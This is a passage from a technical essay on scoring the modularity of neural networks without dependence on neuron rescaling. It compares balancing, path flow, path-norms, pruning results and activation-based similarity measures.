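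In a network balanced with $p = 1$, the total edge weight entering each hidden neuron equals the total leaving it. Summing over each hidden layer shows that all the weight matrices have the same total absolute weight, so no layer can dominate the score. In the earlier network with lanes only in its first layer, balancing with $p = 1$ gives the division into lanes an n-cut of 0.7, halfway between the first layer's 0.4 and the output layer's 1.

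Equal incoming and outgoing totals also prevent rescaling a whole layer from making a division by depth look good. In a balanced network with four hidden layers, dividing the first two hidden layers from the last two always gives an n-cut of 0.4. Shuffled copies get the same value if they are also balanced.

Small groups cannot score close to 0 either, unless they contain both inputs and outputs. Because the totals match at every hidden neuron, the edge weights behave like water flowing from the inputs to the outputs, and one can split the flow into streams that each follow a single path. Suppose a group contains no outputs. Every stream that touches the group must leave it, so a stream of size $f$ adds at least $f$ to the cut weight. It adds at most $2f$ to the volume for each hidden layer and $f$ for the input. With $H$ hidden layers, the group's term in the n-cut is therefore at least

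$$\frac{1}{2H + 1},$$

which is 1/9 for four hidden layers. The same bound holds for groups without inputs.

An optimizer could still exploit the score after balancing. A chain of four neurons, one per layer, starting from an always-black pixel can reach exactly 1/9 without affecting accuracy. But the incentive is much weaker than when only the incoming norms are fixed, because an isolated group can then score nearly 0.

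With $p = 2$ the bound does not hold. Suppose a neuron has 256 equal incoming weights from pixels that no other neuron uses, and one outgoing weight. Balancing gives both sides the same Euclidean norm, but the total absolute weight is then 16 times larger on the incoming side than on the outgoing side. The group formed by the neuron and its pixels has a term of 1/33, compared with 1/3 when $p = 1$.

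The choice of $p$ can also change the score of a whole network. Suppose a network has 256 inputs, 256 hidden neurons and 256 outputs, and each hidden neuron is connected to one input of its own and to all the outputs with equal weights. Splitting each layer in half, with every hidden neuron kept with its input, cuts no edges in the first layer and half the edge weight in the second. Balancing the network with $p = 1$ or $p = 2$ leaves its function unchanged but gives different n-cuts. With $p = 1$, the two layers have equal total weight, and the n-cut is 0.5. With $p = 2$, the second layer has 16 times the total weight of the first, and the n-cut is 0.94.

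An $L_1$ penalty favors balance with $p = 1$, just as an $L_2$ penalty favors balance with $p = 2$. This may partly explain why the survey's pruned $L_1$ networks scored far above their shuffled copies. If the trained networks were close to balance, shuffling would have destroyed it, and some of the copies' low score could come from neurons with lopsided weights or dead ends. Balancing the shuffled copies and scoring them again would show how much these neurons lowered the score.

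One weakness of balancing with $p = 1$ is that duplicating a neuron changes its total edge weight. If a neuron is replaced with two identical copies that each have half its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. But after balancing, each copy has about 0.71 times the original neuron's edge weight, so together they have 1.41 times as much. Using squared weights as the edges of the graph and balancing with $p = 2$ would avoid this. Each copy would then have exactly half the original edge weight, and the score would stay the same if both copies were in one group. The flow argument would also still hold, because the incoming and outgoing squared weights would have equal sums at every neuron. However, squaring gives large weights much more influence, and the scores would no longer be comparable with Filan's.

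### Path conditioning as a rival

Criteria other than the smallest norm can also single out one network. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) choose the rescaled version of a network that they expect to train fastest. They describe a network by a vector $\Phi$ with one entry for each path from an input or a bias to an output, equal to the product of the weights along the path. Rescaling does not change $\Phi$, but it changes how $\Phi$ responds to a gradient step on the weights. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\Phi$ with respect to the weights, the step moves $\Phi$ along $JJ^{\top}$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Phi$. They look for the rescaling that brings $JJ^{\top}$ closest to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that training the weights resembles training $\Phi$ directly.

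A ResNet-18 has about $10^{53}$ paths, so nobody can compute $JJ^{\top}$. However, the much smaller matrix $J^{\top}J$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and with a measure of distance based on determinants, only its diagonal entries $g_i$ matter. If rescaling multiplies weight $i$ by $m_i$, and there are $N$ weights and biases, the quantity to minimize is

$$N \log \sum_i \frac{g_i}{m_i^2} + 2\sum_i \log m_i.$$

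This is convex in the logarithms of the factors, like the sum $S$ for balancing, and the algorithm also updates one neuron at a time. The derivation assumes that $J^{\top}J$ has no zero eigenvalues, but it always has some, because rescaling a neuron changes its weights without changing $\Phi$. Lebeurrier and colleagues use the formula anyway, so it is better seen as a well-motivated heuristic.

In their experiments, they rescaled each network once, before training. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs, while Equi-normalization gave no speedup. A convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy, compared with 77% for both ordinary training and Equi-normalization. Computing the rescaling factors took 22% to 103% as long as one epoch. The advantage was largest at small learning rates and decreased at larger ones.

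For scoring, the two criteria sometimes agree. In a network with one hidden layer, no biases and as many outputs as inputs, minimizing the formula gives exactly the balanced network for $p = 2$. With $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs, minimizing the formula instead makes $k\|u\|^2 - d\|v\|^2$ the same for every hidden neuron. If $d$ is larger than $k$, every neuron's squared outgoing norm is therefore at least $(d-k)/d$ times the average.

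For MNIST, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, that fraction is 0.987. Path conditioning then nearly fixes the norm of outgoing weights, so a neuron with almost no influence on the output keeps outgoing edges of nearly average size. This may help training, since a neuron that starts out weak can still learn something useful. In a trained network, however, it puts edges into the graph that hardly affect what the network computes. Balancing instead shrinks the weights on both sides of such a neuron.

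## The case for building edge weights from paths

Fixing incoming norms and balancing both choose one network from each set of rescaling-equivalent networks, and the score depends on which one they choose. A graph built from quantities that rescaling never changes would not need that choice. The simplest such quantity is the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output. If the path runs from input 0 through hidden neurons 1 and 2 to output 3, rescaling turns its product into

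$$c_1 w_{01}\cdot\frac{c_2}{c_1}\,w_{12}\cdot\frac{1}{c_2}\,w_{23} = w_{01}\,w_{12}\,w_{23}.$$

The factors cancel in the same way on a path of any length.

### Path-norms and Path-SGD

The vector of all these products is the $\Phi$ used in path-conditioned training, and is known as the *path-lifting*. Its norm is a *path-norm*:

$$\|\Phi\|_p = \Big(\sum_{\text{paths}} \prod_{\text{edges on the path}} |w_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

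A fully connected network of the size Filan and colleagues used has about 34 trillion paths, but we can sum over them without listing each one. We replace every weight $w_{ij}$ by $|w_{ij}|^p$, feed in 1 at every input, add up the outputs and take the $p$-th root. This works because multiplying out the nested sums gives exactly one term per path.

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) built the optimizer *Path-SGD* on the path-norm, which they took from earlier work. They started from max-norm regularization, which limits the largest incoming norm of any neuron and works well for ReLU networks. Rescaling changes that largest norm, so they looked for its smallest value among all rescaling-equivalent networks. For a network with $L$ weight matrices, no biases and one output, this smallest value raised to the power $L$ is the path-norm $\|\Phi\|_p$. If every hidden neuron is rescaled to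 have an incoming norm of $\kappa$, the output neuron has an incoming norm of $\|\Phi\|_p/\kappa^{L-1}$. The larger of these two norms is smallest when they are equal, which happens at $\kappa^L = \|\Phi\|_p$.

Neyshabur and colleagues state this result for any number of outputs, but it fails for more than one. In the example with two hidden neurons and all weights 1, every neuron has an incoming 1-norm of 2 and no rescaling lowers the largest of these norms, so the left side is $2^2 = 4$. But the network has eight paths, so its path 1-norm is 8. The result holds if we instead compute a path-norm for each output separately and take the largest, which is 4 here. This corrected result follows from a theorem that Gonon and colleagues prove for networks with several outputs.

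Path-SGD divides the gradient for each weight by a number $\gamma$. For $p = 2$, $\gamma$ is the sum, over all paths through the weight, of the squared product of the other weights on the path. If rescaling multiplies a weight by $m$, it divides the weight's gradient by $m$ and $\gamma$ by $m^2$. The step is therefore multiplied by $m$, as the weight was, so equivalent networks stay equivalent throughout training.

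Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons. They rescaled randomly chosen neurons before training, typically by factors of around 10. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad then did so badly that many of their error curves lay outside the plotted range, while the rescaling did not change Path-SGD's curves. Path-SGD also often learned faster from ordinary starting weights, though on CIFAR-100 stochastic gradient descent ended with a slightly lower test error.

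### What path values determine

Path values are closely tied to the function a network computes. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, write each output as a sum over the paths that end there. Without biases, output $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{\text{paths } \pi \text{ to } k} x_{\pi}\,a_\pi(x)\,\Phi_\pi,$$

where $x_\pi$ is the value of the input at which the path starts, and $a_\pi(x)$ is 1 if every hidden neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. The path values and the activation patterns together therefore give the output for every input.

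Path values alone do not determine the function a network computes. Gonon and colleagues give the example of a single chain with one hidden neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ if both weights are 1 and $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ if both are −1. The path value is 1 in both cases, but the first function is zero for negative inputs and the second is zero for positive inputs. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that path values and the signs of the weights and biases together determine the function.

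Conversely, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that two networks with the same path values and signs are rescaling-equivalent, except in degenerate cases. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all 0, every path through it has value 0 whatever its incoming weights are. So path values and signs preserve almost all the information about the weights that rescaling doesn't change.

### From path values to edge weights

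A path-norm can't measure clusterability, because it is one number for the whole network and doesn't show which neurons are connected. The toy network with two lanes has weights of 4 within lanes and 1 between them, so its path 1-norm is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. A network of the same shape with all weights equal to 2.5 also has a path 1-norm of 50, but it has no lanes, and its n-cut is 1 instead of 0.4.

The n-cut needs a number for every edge. The *path flow* of an edge is the share of the path 1-norm that passes through it. Let $P_i$ be the total weight of all paths from the inputs to neuron $i$, and $Q_j$ the total weight of all paths from neuron $j$ to the outputs, using absolute values throughout. Set $P = 1$ at the inputs and $Q = 1$ at the outputs, and compute the rest layer by layer:

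$$P_j = \sum_i P_i\,|w_{ij}|, \qquad Q_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|\,Q_j.$$

Every path through the edge from $i$ to $j$ consists of a path to $i$, the edge itself and a path from $j$, so the path flow is

$$F_{ij} = P_i\,|w_{ij}|\,Q_j.$$

Without biases, path flow has three useful properties:

- **Rescaling leaves it unchanged.** Rescaling turns $P_i$ into $c_i P_i$, $|w_{ij}|$ into $(c_j/c_i)\,|w_{ij}|$ and $Q_j$ into $Q_j/c_j$. All the factors cancel in the product.
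- **The flow into a hidden neuron equals the flow out of it.** Adding $F_{ij}$ over all $i$ gives $P_j Q_j$, and adding $F_{jk}$ over all $k$ gives the same.
- **Every weight matrix has the same total flow.** Each path uses exactly one edge from each matrix, so the flows in any matrix add up to the path 1-norm.

In the example with two hidden neurons, rescaling by $c$ makes the weights into $h_1$ equal to $c$ and the weights out of it equal to $1/c$. The path weight from $h_1$ to the outputs is $2/c$, so an edge into $h_1$ has flow $1 \cdot c \cdot 2/c = 2$. An edge out of $h_1$ has flow $2c \cdot 1/c \cdot 1 = 2$. The same calculation gives a flow of 2 for each edge of $h_2$. Since all eight flows are 2, the n-cut is 1 for every $c$, whereas the raw weights gave an n-cut of 0.02 at $c = 10$.

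Path flow also reflects real structure. In the network with two lanes, edges within a lane have a flow of 20 and edges between lanes have a flow of 5, so the n-cut is still 0.4. If only the first layer has lanes, the n-cut is 0.7, the same as after balancing with $p = 1$.

The absolute path values can also be recovered from the flow graph. A path's absolute product equals the product of its edge flows divided by the product of the flows through its hidden neurons. The flow graph therefore contains the same information as the path-lifting, apart from signs.

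### Path flow as a pruning score

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) arrived at the same formula in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, while looking for a way to prune networks before training. Their method, SynFlow, computes the path 1-norm $R$, takes its derivative with respect to each weight and multiplies each derivative by its weight. Since $R$ is linear in each absolute weight, this gives the part of $R$ that comes from paths through that edge. Standard software can therefore compute every path flow with one forward and one backward pass.

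Tanaka and colleagues also prove that flow in equals flow out when $R$ is replaced by another function of the outputs, provided the score is still the derivative times the weight. When that function is the training loss, the law becomes the identity that makes gradient flow conserve a neuron's norm gap.

Equal layer totals are as useful for the n-cut here as after balancing with $p = 1$, but they create a problem for pruning. In a network with 784 inputs, ten outputs and hidden layers of 256 neurons, the first matrix has 200,704 weights and the last has 2,560. Both have the same total flow, so the average flow per weight is 78 times lower in the first matrix. Removing the lowest-scoring weights all at once could therefore delete the whole first matrix. SynFlow avoids this by pruning in 100 rounds and recomputing the flows each time, so the remaining weights in a layer score higher as the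 layer shrinks. Pruning by path flow before clustering should use the same procedure.

Tanaka and colleagues compared SynFlow with other methods on 12 combinations of architecture and image dataset. SynFlow consistently beat the others once fewer than about one weight in 32 remained. When more weights remained, two methods that use training data sometimes did better.

### The n-cut as a statement about random paths

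Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut using a random draw of edge stubs. When the edge weights are path flows, this interpretation can be stated in terms of the network's paths. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues, 2019) divides each absolute path product by the path 1-norm, which makes the products a probability distribution over paths. The probability that a path drawn from this distribution uses a given edge is the edge's flow divided by the path 1-norm.

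Suppose we draw a path from this distribution, then pick one of its edges and one end of that edge at random. If that end is a neuron in group $X$, the probability that the other end lies outside $X$ is exactly $X$'s term in the n-cut. A low n-cut therefore means that the heaviest paths mostly stay in one group.

Theisen and colleagues sampled paths to build approximate copies of trained networks. The distribution has a Markov structure, so each neuron in a path depends only on the one before it, and they could sample a path layer by layer. The copy weights each edge based on how many sampled paths used it. They tested this on networks with hidden layers of 600, 400 and 200 neurons, all with 100% training accuracy. With a million sampled paths, the copies reached 100% accuracy on MNIST, but only 80% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-10 with random labels. This suggests that heavy paths matter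 for what a network computes, at least on an easy task. It is weaker evidence that a few paths suffice, because the MNIST network has only about 790,000 weights, fewer than the number of paths sampled.

The weight of the cut edges also limits how much the groups can influence each other. Gonon and colleagues prove that when a set of weights is deleted, the absolute changes in the outputs add up to at most the sum of the weights' path flows, multiplied by the largest absolute input value or by 1, whichever is larger. In the network with two lanes, the four edges between the lanes have a total flow of 20, so deleting them changes the outputs by at most 20 in total if the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The actual maximum with all weights positive is 18, because the bound counts a path twice if it crosses between the lanes twice. The raw weights of the cut edges give no such guarantee, since rescaling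 can make them arbitrarily small.

Tanaka, Theisen, Gonon and their colleagues use path flow for pruning, compression and error bounds, not for dividing neurons into groups. The n-cuts above are derived from the definition of path flow and still need testing on trained networks.

### Weak, duplicated and isolated neurons

Path flow is not a normalization convention, because the flows are generally not the weights of any rescaled version of the network. But it is related to the convention of fixing the incoming norm. If every hidden neuron's absolute incoming weights add up to 1, the absolute weight from $i$ to $j$ is the share of $j$'s flow that comes from $i$. Path flow multiplies this share by the total flow through $j$. A hidden neuron with only very weak paths to the output therefore has weak edges, whereas under the incoming-norm convention its incoming edges would be as strong as any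 other hidden neuron's. A neuron with no outgoing weights has no flow and drops out of the graph.

Balancing also weakens such a neuron, but less. In a network with one hidden layer, if one neuron's product of incoming and outgoing norms is 100 times another's, balancing with $p = 1$ gives it 10 times the edge weight, while path flow gives it 100 times. Strong neurons therefore influence the groups more under path flow. This seems right for finding which parts of the network carry the most signal, though it could hide weaker modules.

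Duplicated neurons are easier to handle with path flow than with balancing. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with its outgoing weights halved, raises its total edge weight after balancing but leaves its total flow unchanged. This is also a reason to use absolute products instead of squared ones, which would be equally unaffected by rescaling but would give the two copies together only half the original flow. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant does no harm either, because every path ends at an output and all flows therefore change by the same factor.

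The lower limit of $1/(2H+1)$ for groups without both inputs and outputs still holds, because its proof used only the fact that flow in equals flow out. A chain of neurons from an always-black pixel can still reach this limit, however small its flow, so the score can still be exploited.

Theisen and colleagues close this loophole in one version of their path distribution by multiplying each path by the average absolute value of its input over the dataset. A pixel that is always black then contributes no flow, and its chain disappears from the graph. The score now depends on the data as well as the weights, but only through this one average per input.

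### Tests on trained networks

Pruning can test whether path flow identifies the weights that matter. Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and removed the weights with the lowest path flow, which they call path-magnitude. They then reset the remaining weights to the values they had after five epochs of training, and retrained the network. For comparison, they repeated the procedure but removed the smallest weights instead, once on the network as trained and once after multiplying random channels by 1, 128 or 4,096 and compensating in the next layer. The unpruned network had a test accuracy of 67.7%.

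| Weights removed | Lowest path flow | Smallest weights | Smallest weights after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

Rescaling ruined magnitude pruning at high pruning levels but did not change which weights path-flow pruning selected. Without rescaling, magnitude pruning did slightly better than path-flow pruning at every level. This gives some support to the view that ordinary training leaves weights at a usable scale, at least with the weight decay Gonon and colleagues used. They call the experiment a proof of concept and used settings designed for magnitude pruning.

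Path flows are quick to compute. Gonon and colleagues computed all of them in 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and 61 milliseconds for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. Their method covers skip connections, pooling and batch normalization, but not attention. With skip connections, paths have different lengths and the total flow can differ between layers, but the flow into each hidden neuron still equals the flow out of it.

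Rouchouse and colleagues apply paths to PAC-Bayes bounds in generalization theory. Such a bound limits a network's expected error on new data to its training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a distribution over weights chosen after training differs from one fixed beforehand. Rescaling can make this divergence arbitrarily large without changing the network's function. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that comparing the distributions of path values and signs instead gives a valid bound that is never worse than the one based on weights.

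They could not compute the divergence between path distributions in general, even for simple distributions over the weights. Instead they searched for the rescaling that minimizes the ordinary divergence, a problem that becomes convex after a change of variables. For fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this rescaling typically made the divergence four times smaller and halved the bound. Some bounds fell below 1, the level below which they constrain the error rate. The theory supports path quantities, but the measured gains came from choosing a good rescaling of the weights, as a normalization convention does. Path flow is much easier to compute than the divergence between path distributions because it needs only one number per edge.

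### The shuffle test still needs a convention

Path flow alone makes absolute clusterability independent of rescaling, but not relative clusterability. If someone shuffles the trained weights and then computes path flows, the path flows of the shuffled copies depend on how the neurons were scaled before the shuffle. Two equivalent networks would therefore have the same n-cut but could get different p-values.

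One solution is to balance the network, shuffle its weights and compute the path flows of each shuffled copy. Equivalent networks then have the same set of possible copies, but the result depends on using balancing rather than another convention. Another solution is to shuffle the flows within each layer, much as Filan and colleagues shuffle edge weights in convolutional networks. This needs no convention, but in the copies, the flow into a neuron no longer equals the flow out of it. Small groups in the copies can then score lower than any comparable group in a real flow graph, which would make the trained network look less clusterable than it should.

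### Biases, cancellation and inactive paths

Biases need their own paths, so Bona-Pellissier and colleagues start extra paths at every hidden neuron and multiply the neuron's bias by the weights along each path to the output. Rescaling doesn't change this product, because the neuron's factor multiplies the bias and divides the next weight. But if bias paths count toward the flow, more flow leaves a neuron through its outgoing weights than enters through its incoming weights, so later layers have larger totals.

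Adding a vertex for each bias would restore the balance, but it would also add an edge that never needs cutting. A single vertex for all the biases would connect neurons that have nothing else in common. The simplest option is to count only paths from the inputs, since Filan's graph leaves out biases too. All three properties of path flow then hold, and shifting the data by a constant doesn't affect the score. However, a neuron driven mostly by its bias looks weaker than it is.

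Path flow also ignores signs, so it doesn't detect when paths cancel. Suppose an input in one lane feeds two hidden neurons with weight 1 each, and these feed an output in the other lane with weights 5 and −5. The two contributions always add up to 0, but the total path flow between the lanes is 10. The ordinary weight graph has the same problem.

The sum of absolute path values can be far larger than the network's actual effect on its output. Gonon and colleagues used the path 1-norm of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to compute a bound on generalization error, and the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude above the observed error. Other steps in the bound may account for part of the excess. The n-cut is a ratio, so overestimating every edge weight by the same factor would not change it. However, paths may cancel each other more in some parts of a network than in others, which would make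 the overestimate uneven.

Finally, path flow counts paths that are never active. If $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1)$, then $h_2$ always outputs 0, but the path through both neurons still counts in full. Whether other paths are active depends on the data. A first-layer neuron with only negative weights and no bias never fires on images with no negative pixel values, though it would fire on negative inputs. Its path flow can be as large as any other neuron's, and we can't tell from the weights alone which inputs the network will receive.

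## The case for measuring activations instead of weights

Another response to rescaling is to run the network on data and score its neurons' activations, since the weights alone don't show which inputs the network will receive. On this view, a network is modular if little information passes between its modules compared with the amount that passes within them, and a weight counts only to the extent that it carries information. The score should therefore ignore paths that are never active or that always cancel, but it should take biases into account because they can determine whether a neuron fires.

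Filan, who helped develop the weight graph, accepts part of this argument. In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), he argues that modularity helps people understand a network only if the modules have some functional relevance.

### Measuring the information that neurons exchange

Information theory measures the information in a signal in bits. Suppose a neuron reacts only to whether its input is above zero. If the input is above zero for half of all images, the neuron receives 1 bit per image. If it is above zero for nine images in ten, the neuron receives only 0.47 bits per image, even if the weight is the same.

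The standard measure for two neurons $B$ and $C$ is their mutual information,

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b,c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)},$$

which is 0 when the two are independent. Rescaling a neuron relabels its values without changing their probabilities, so the mutual information stays the same. In practice one sorts activations into bins, and the bins then have to stretch with the neuron, as deciles do.

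Mutual information measures what two neurons share, which can differ from what one sends to the other. Suppose one part of a network estimates a person's height and another part estimates their shoe size, with no connections between the two parts. Their neurons will still have high mutual information, because tall people tend to have big feet. Conditioning on the input doesn't help, because every neuron is a deterministic function of the input. Once the input is known, the mutual information between any two neurons is zero, even if one sends information to the other.

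Interventions avoid this problem. We run the network on the data again, but set $B$ to values drawn from its usual distribution regardless of the input, and record how $C$ responds. Writing $do(B=b)$ for this forced setting, the information that $B$ sends to $C$ is

$$\sum_{b} P(b) \sum_{c} P(c \mid do(B=b))\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid do(B=b))}{P(c)}.$$

Suppose the input is a single random bit. If $B$ and $C$ each copy the input separately, their mutual information is 1 bit, but this measure gives 0. If $C$ copies $B$ instead, both measures give 1 bit.

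The formula takes $P(c)$ from the ordinary run, so the sum is infinite if an intervention pushes $C$ to a value that it never takes on the data. Replacing $P(c)$ in the denominator with the distribution of $C$ under the interventions would fix this.

We could turn measurements of pairs of neurons into a clusterability score by finding the division of the network whose groups exchange the least information, and comparing that amount with the average over all divisions. This would take a lot of computation, although sampling divisions would reduce it. It is also unclear how to intervene when two groups span several layers and send information in both directions.

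*Identification of Natural Modularity* (2022) uses information for another purpose, to decide how many groups a graph has. It looks for a "scale-free" measure, where scale means the number of groups, not the size of the weights. In an unweighted graph, it calls $k$ a natural module number if exactly one division into $k$ groups has the lowest n-cut. Stating $k$ is then enough to identify that division.

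Its example is a deck of cards, with an edge between any two cards of the same suit or the same face value. The natural module numbers are 1, 4, 13 and 52. Two is not one of them, because there are three equally good ways to pair up the four suits. The n-cut alone would not single out the suits, since it is 0.27 for two piles, 0.8 for the four suits and 10.4 for the thirteen face values. (The post gives 0.2 for the suits, which is the n-cut divided by the number of groups.)

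This definition does not yet work for weighted graphs. Small differences between weights break ties, so nearly every $k$ has a unique best division. Rescaling can create such differences. It can't affect the unweighted version, because it never turns a zero weight into a nonzero one. But the unweighted version treats every nonzero weight the same, so it can't detect structure in a fully connected network.

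### Two edge weights that rescaling leaves unchanged

Simpler activation measures are already practical. They work because rescaling multiplies neuron $j$'s activation by the same $c_j > 0$ on every input.

To compute the Spearman rank correlation of two neurons, we rank the inputs by each neuron's activation and take the ordinary correlation of the two sets of ranks. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number does not change their order, so the correlation stays the same.

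**Activation-scaled weight.** Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of neuron $i$'s activation over a dataset. We multiply the absolute weight by the sender's standard deviation and divide it by the receiver's. Rescaling then gives

$$\frac{c_j}{c_i}\,|w_{ij}| \cdot \frac{c_i\,\sigma_i}{c_j\,\sigma_j} = |w_{ij}|\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j}.$$

These edges are the weights of a network in which every neuron has a standard deviation of 1. The measure is therefore a normalization convention that depends on data, much like setting $\gamma = 1$ in batch normalization. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't affect the measure. Neurons that never vary have $\sigma = 0$ and must be deleted first, as dead neurons are before balancing. This also removes pixels that are always black.

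In the earlier network with two hidden neurons and all weights 1, suppose the inputs are independent, never negative, and have variance 1. Each hidden neuron then has a standard deviation of √2, and each output has a standard deviation of 2√2. The activation-scaled weights are 0.71 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second. Rescaling $h_1$ by 10 and $h_2$ by 1/10 does not change these scaled weights. The division that scored 0.02 on the rescaled weights scores 1.01 on the activation-scaled weights, whatever the rescaling factor.

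In this network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ always compute the same value, so their rank correlation is 1 and the correlation graph joins them with the strongest possible edge, although no weight connects them. Unlike a graph of activation-scaled weights, which groups neurons that feed into each other, a correlation graph therefore groups neurons that behave alike.

Neither graph shows whether the rest of the network uses a neuron's signal. For example, the earlier hidden neuron reads only one corner pixel and has outgoing weights of 0. If it has no bias and its weight from the pixel is positive, its rank correlation with the pixel and its activation-scaled weight are both 1, however rarely the pixel lights up. The neuron and the pixel can therefore still form an isolated group in the graph of activation-scaled weights.

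### Clustering by weights and by correlations

Hod and colleagues tested whether clustering neurons by correlation gives better groups than clustering them by weight. They clustered each network using the weight graph and, separately, a graph whose edges are weighted by the squared Spearman correlation between neurons on a validation set. They computed the correlations from activations before the ReLU, because they expected the size of a negative value to carry information too. For each graph, they clustered either the whole network or each layer together with its neighbors. They then split any group that spanned several layers into one group per layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

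They used four tests:

- **Accuracy drop.** They deleted the group and measured how much accuracy the network lost. A large loss means that the group is important.
- **Class range.** They measured how unevenly this loss fell on the different classes. A wide range suggests that the group specializes in certain classes.
- **Visualization score.** They optimized an image to make the sum of the group's absolute activations as large as possible. A high sum suggests that the neurons respond to related features.
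- **Output entropy.** They gave this image to the network and measured how uncertain its prediction was. Low entropy suggests that the group is tied to one class.

To combine the results, they converted each group's rank among its random counterparts into a percentile $p_i$, where lower is better, and computed the Fisher statistic $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i$. Random groups would give about 0.98. Higher values mean that unusually many groups did well, even if the typical group did not. Each cell below lists the value for clustering the whole network, then the value for clustering by layer.

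| Network | Graph | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 / 2.05 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 1.32 / 1.21 | 0.92 / 1.23 |
| | Correlations | 1.46 / 1.69 | 1.00 / 1.03 | 1.34 / 1.36 | 1.15 / 1.12 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 / 1.10 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 1.10 / 1.02 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| | Correlations | 1.73 / 1.46 | 0.70 / 0.92 | 1.09 / 1.05 | 0.90 / 0.98 |
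| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 / 1.15 | 2.12 / 1.27 | 1.46 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| | Correlations | 1.40 / 1.56 | 0.97 / 1.03 | 2.34 / 2.67 | 1.08 / 1.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 / 2.15 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 1.72 / 1.90 | 1.19 / 1.06 |
| | Correlations | 1.89 / 1.66 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 1.82 / 1.85 | 1.07 / 0.98 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 / 2.23 | 1.03 / 1.00 |
| | Correlations | – | – | 1.87 / 2.01 | 1.10 / 0.98 |
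| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 / 1.29 | 1.13 / 0.99 | – | – |
| | Correlations | 1.30 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.96 | – | – |

Hod and colleagues were surprised to find no clear difference between the two graphs, because the weight graph contains no information about how the network behaves when it runs. With both graphs, they found important groups of neurons and groups that responded to related features, but neither graph worked well for finding groups tied to particular classes.

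The correlation graph is clearly ahead only in the visualization scores for VGG on CIFAR-10, and that test favors it because the graph and the score capture nearly the same property. The graph groups neurons whose activations are correlated, positively or negatively, and the score measures whether one image can drive all of a group's activations far from zero.

The visualization score also depends on neuron scale, because a neuron rescaled by 100 would dominate the score of any group containing it. The accuracy drop is a better test here because deleting a group has the same effect in every rescaling-equivalent network. When Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network, the weight graph had the higher accuracy-drop statistic in four of the five networks they tested this way. When they clustered by layer, it had the higher statistic in two.

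These results support scoring trained weights as they are, at least for identifying groups of neurons to investigate further. But none of the networks had been rescaled after training. Rescaling could change the groups found in the weight graph, but not those found in the correlation graph.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

Measuring activations still requires choosing what to measure about them. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes *upstream* measures, which compare how two neurons respond to inputs, from *downstream* measures, which compare how they affect the output. It defines two measures of each kind for neurons in the same layer. Here, $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the network's outputs, $L$ is the loss, and $\langle\cdot\rangle$ is an average over the dataset.

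| Measure | Type | Similarity $S_{ij}$ | Rescaling multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | $\lvert\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_j)\rvert$ | $c_i c_j$ |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | $\lvert\langle \nabla_x h_i \cdot \nabla_x h_j \rangle\rvert$ | $c_i c_j$ |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | $\lvert\langle \partial y/\partial h_i \cdot \partial y/\partial h_j \rangle\rvert$ | $1/(c_i c_j)$ |
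| Loss Hessian | Downstream | $\lvert\langle \partial^2 L/\partial h_i\,\partial h_j \rangle\rvert$ | $1/(c_i c_j)$ |

The last column, which follows from the definitions, shows that rescaling changes all four measures, so using activations is not enough to solve the problem. Rescaling a neuron by a large factor makes it look more similar to its upstream neighbors and less similar to its downstream ones.

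Lange and colleagues also test a normalized version of each measure,

$$\hat S_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}\,S_{jj}}}.$$

Rescaling multiplies $S_{ij}$ and $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ by the same factor, so it doesn't change any of the four normalized measures. The only exception is that an extreme rescaling could bring the denominator so close to 0 that a small constant replaces it. Lange and colleagues introduced the normalization for other reasons, such as keeping a few highly variable neurons from dominating the score.

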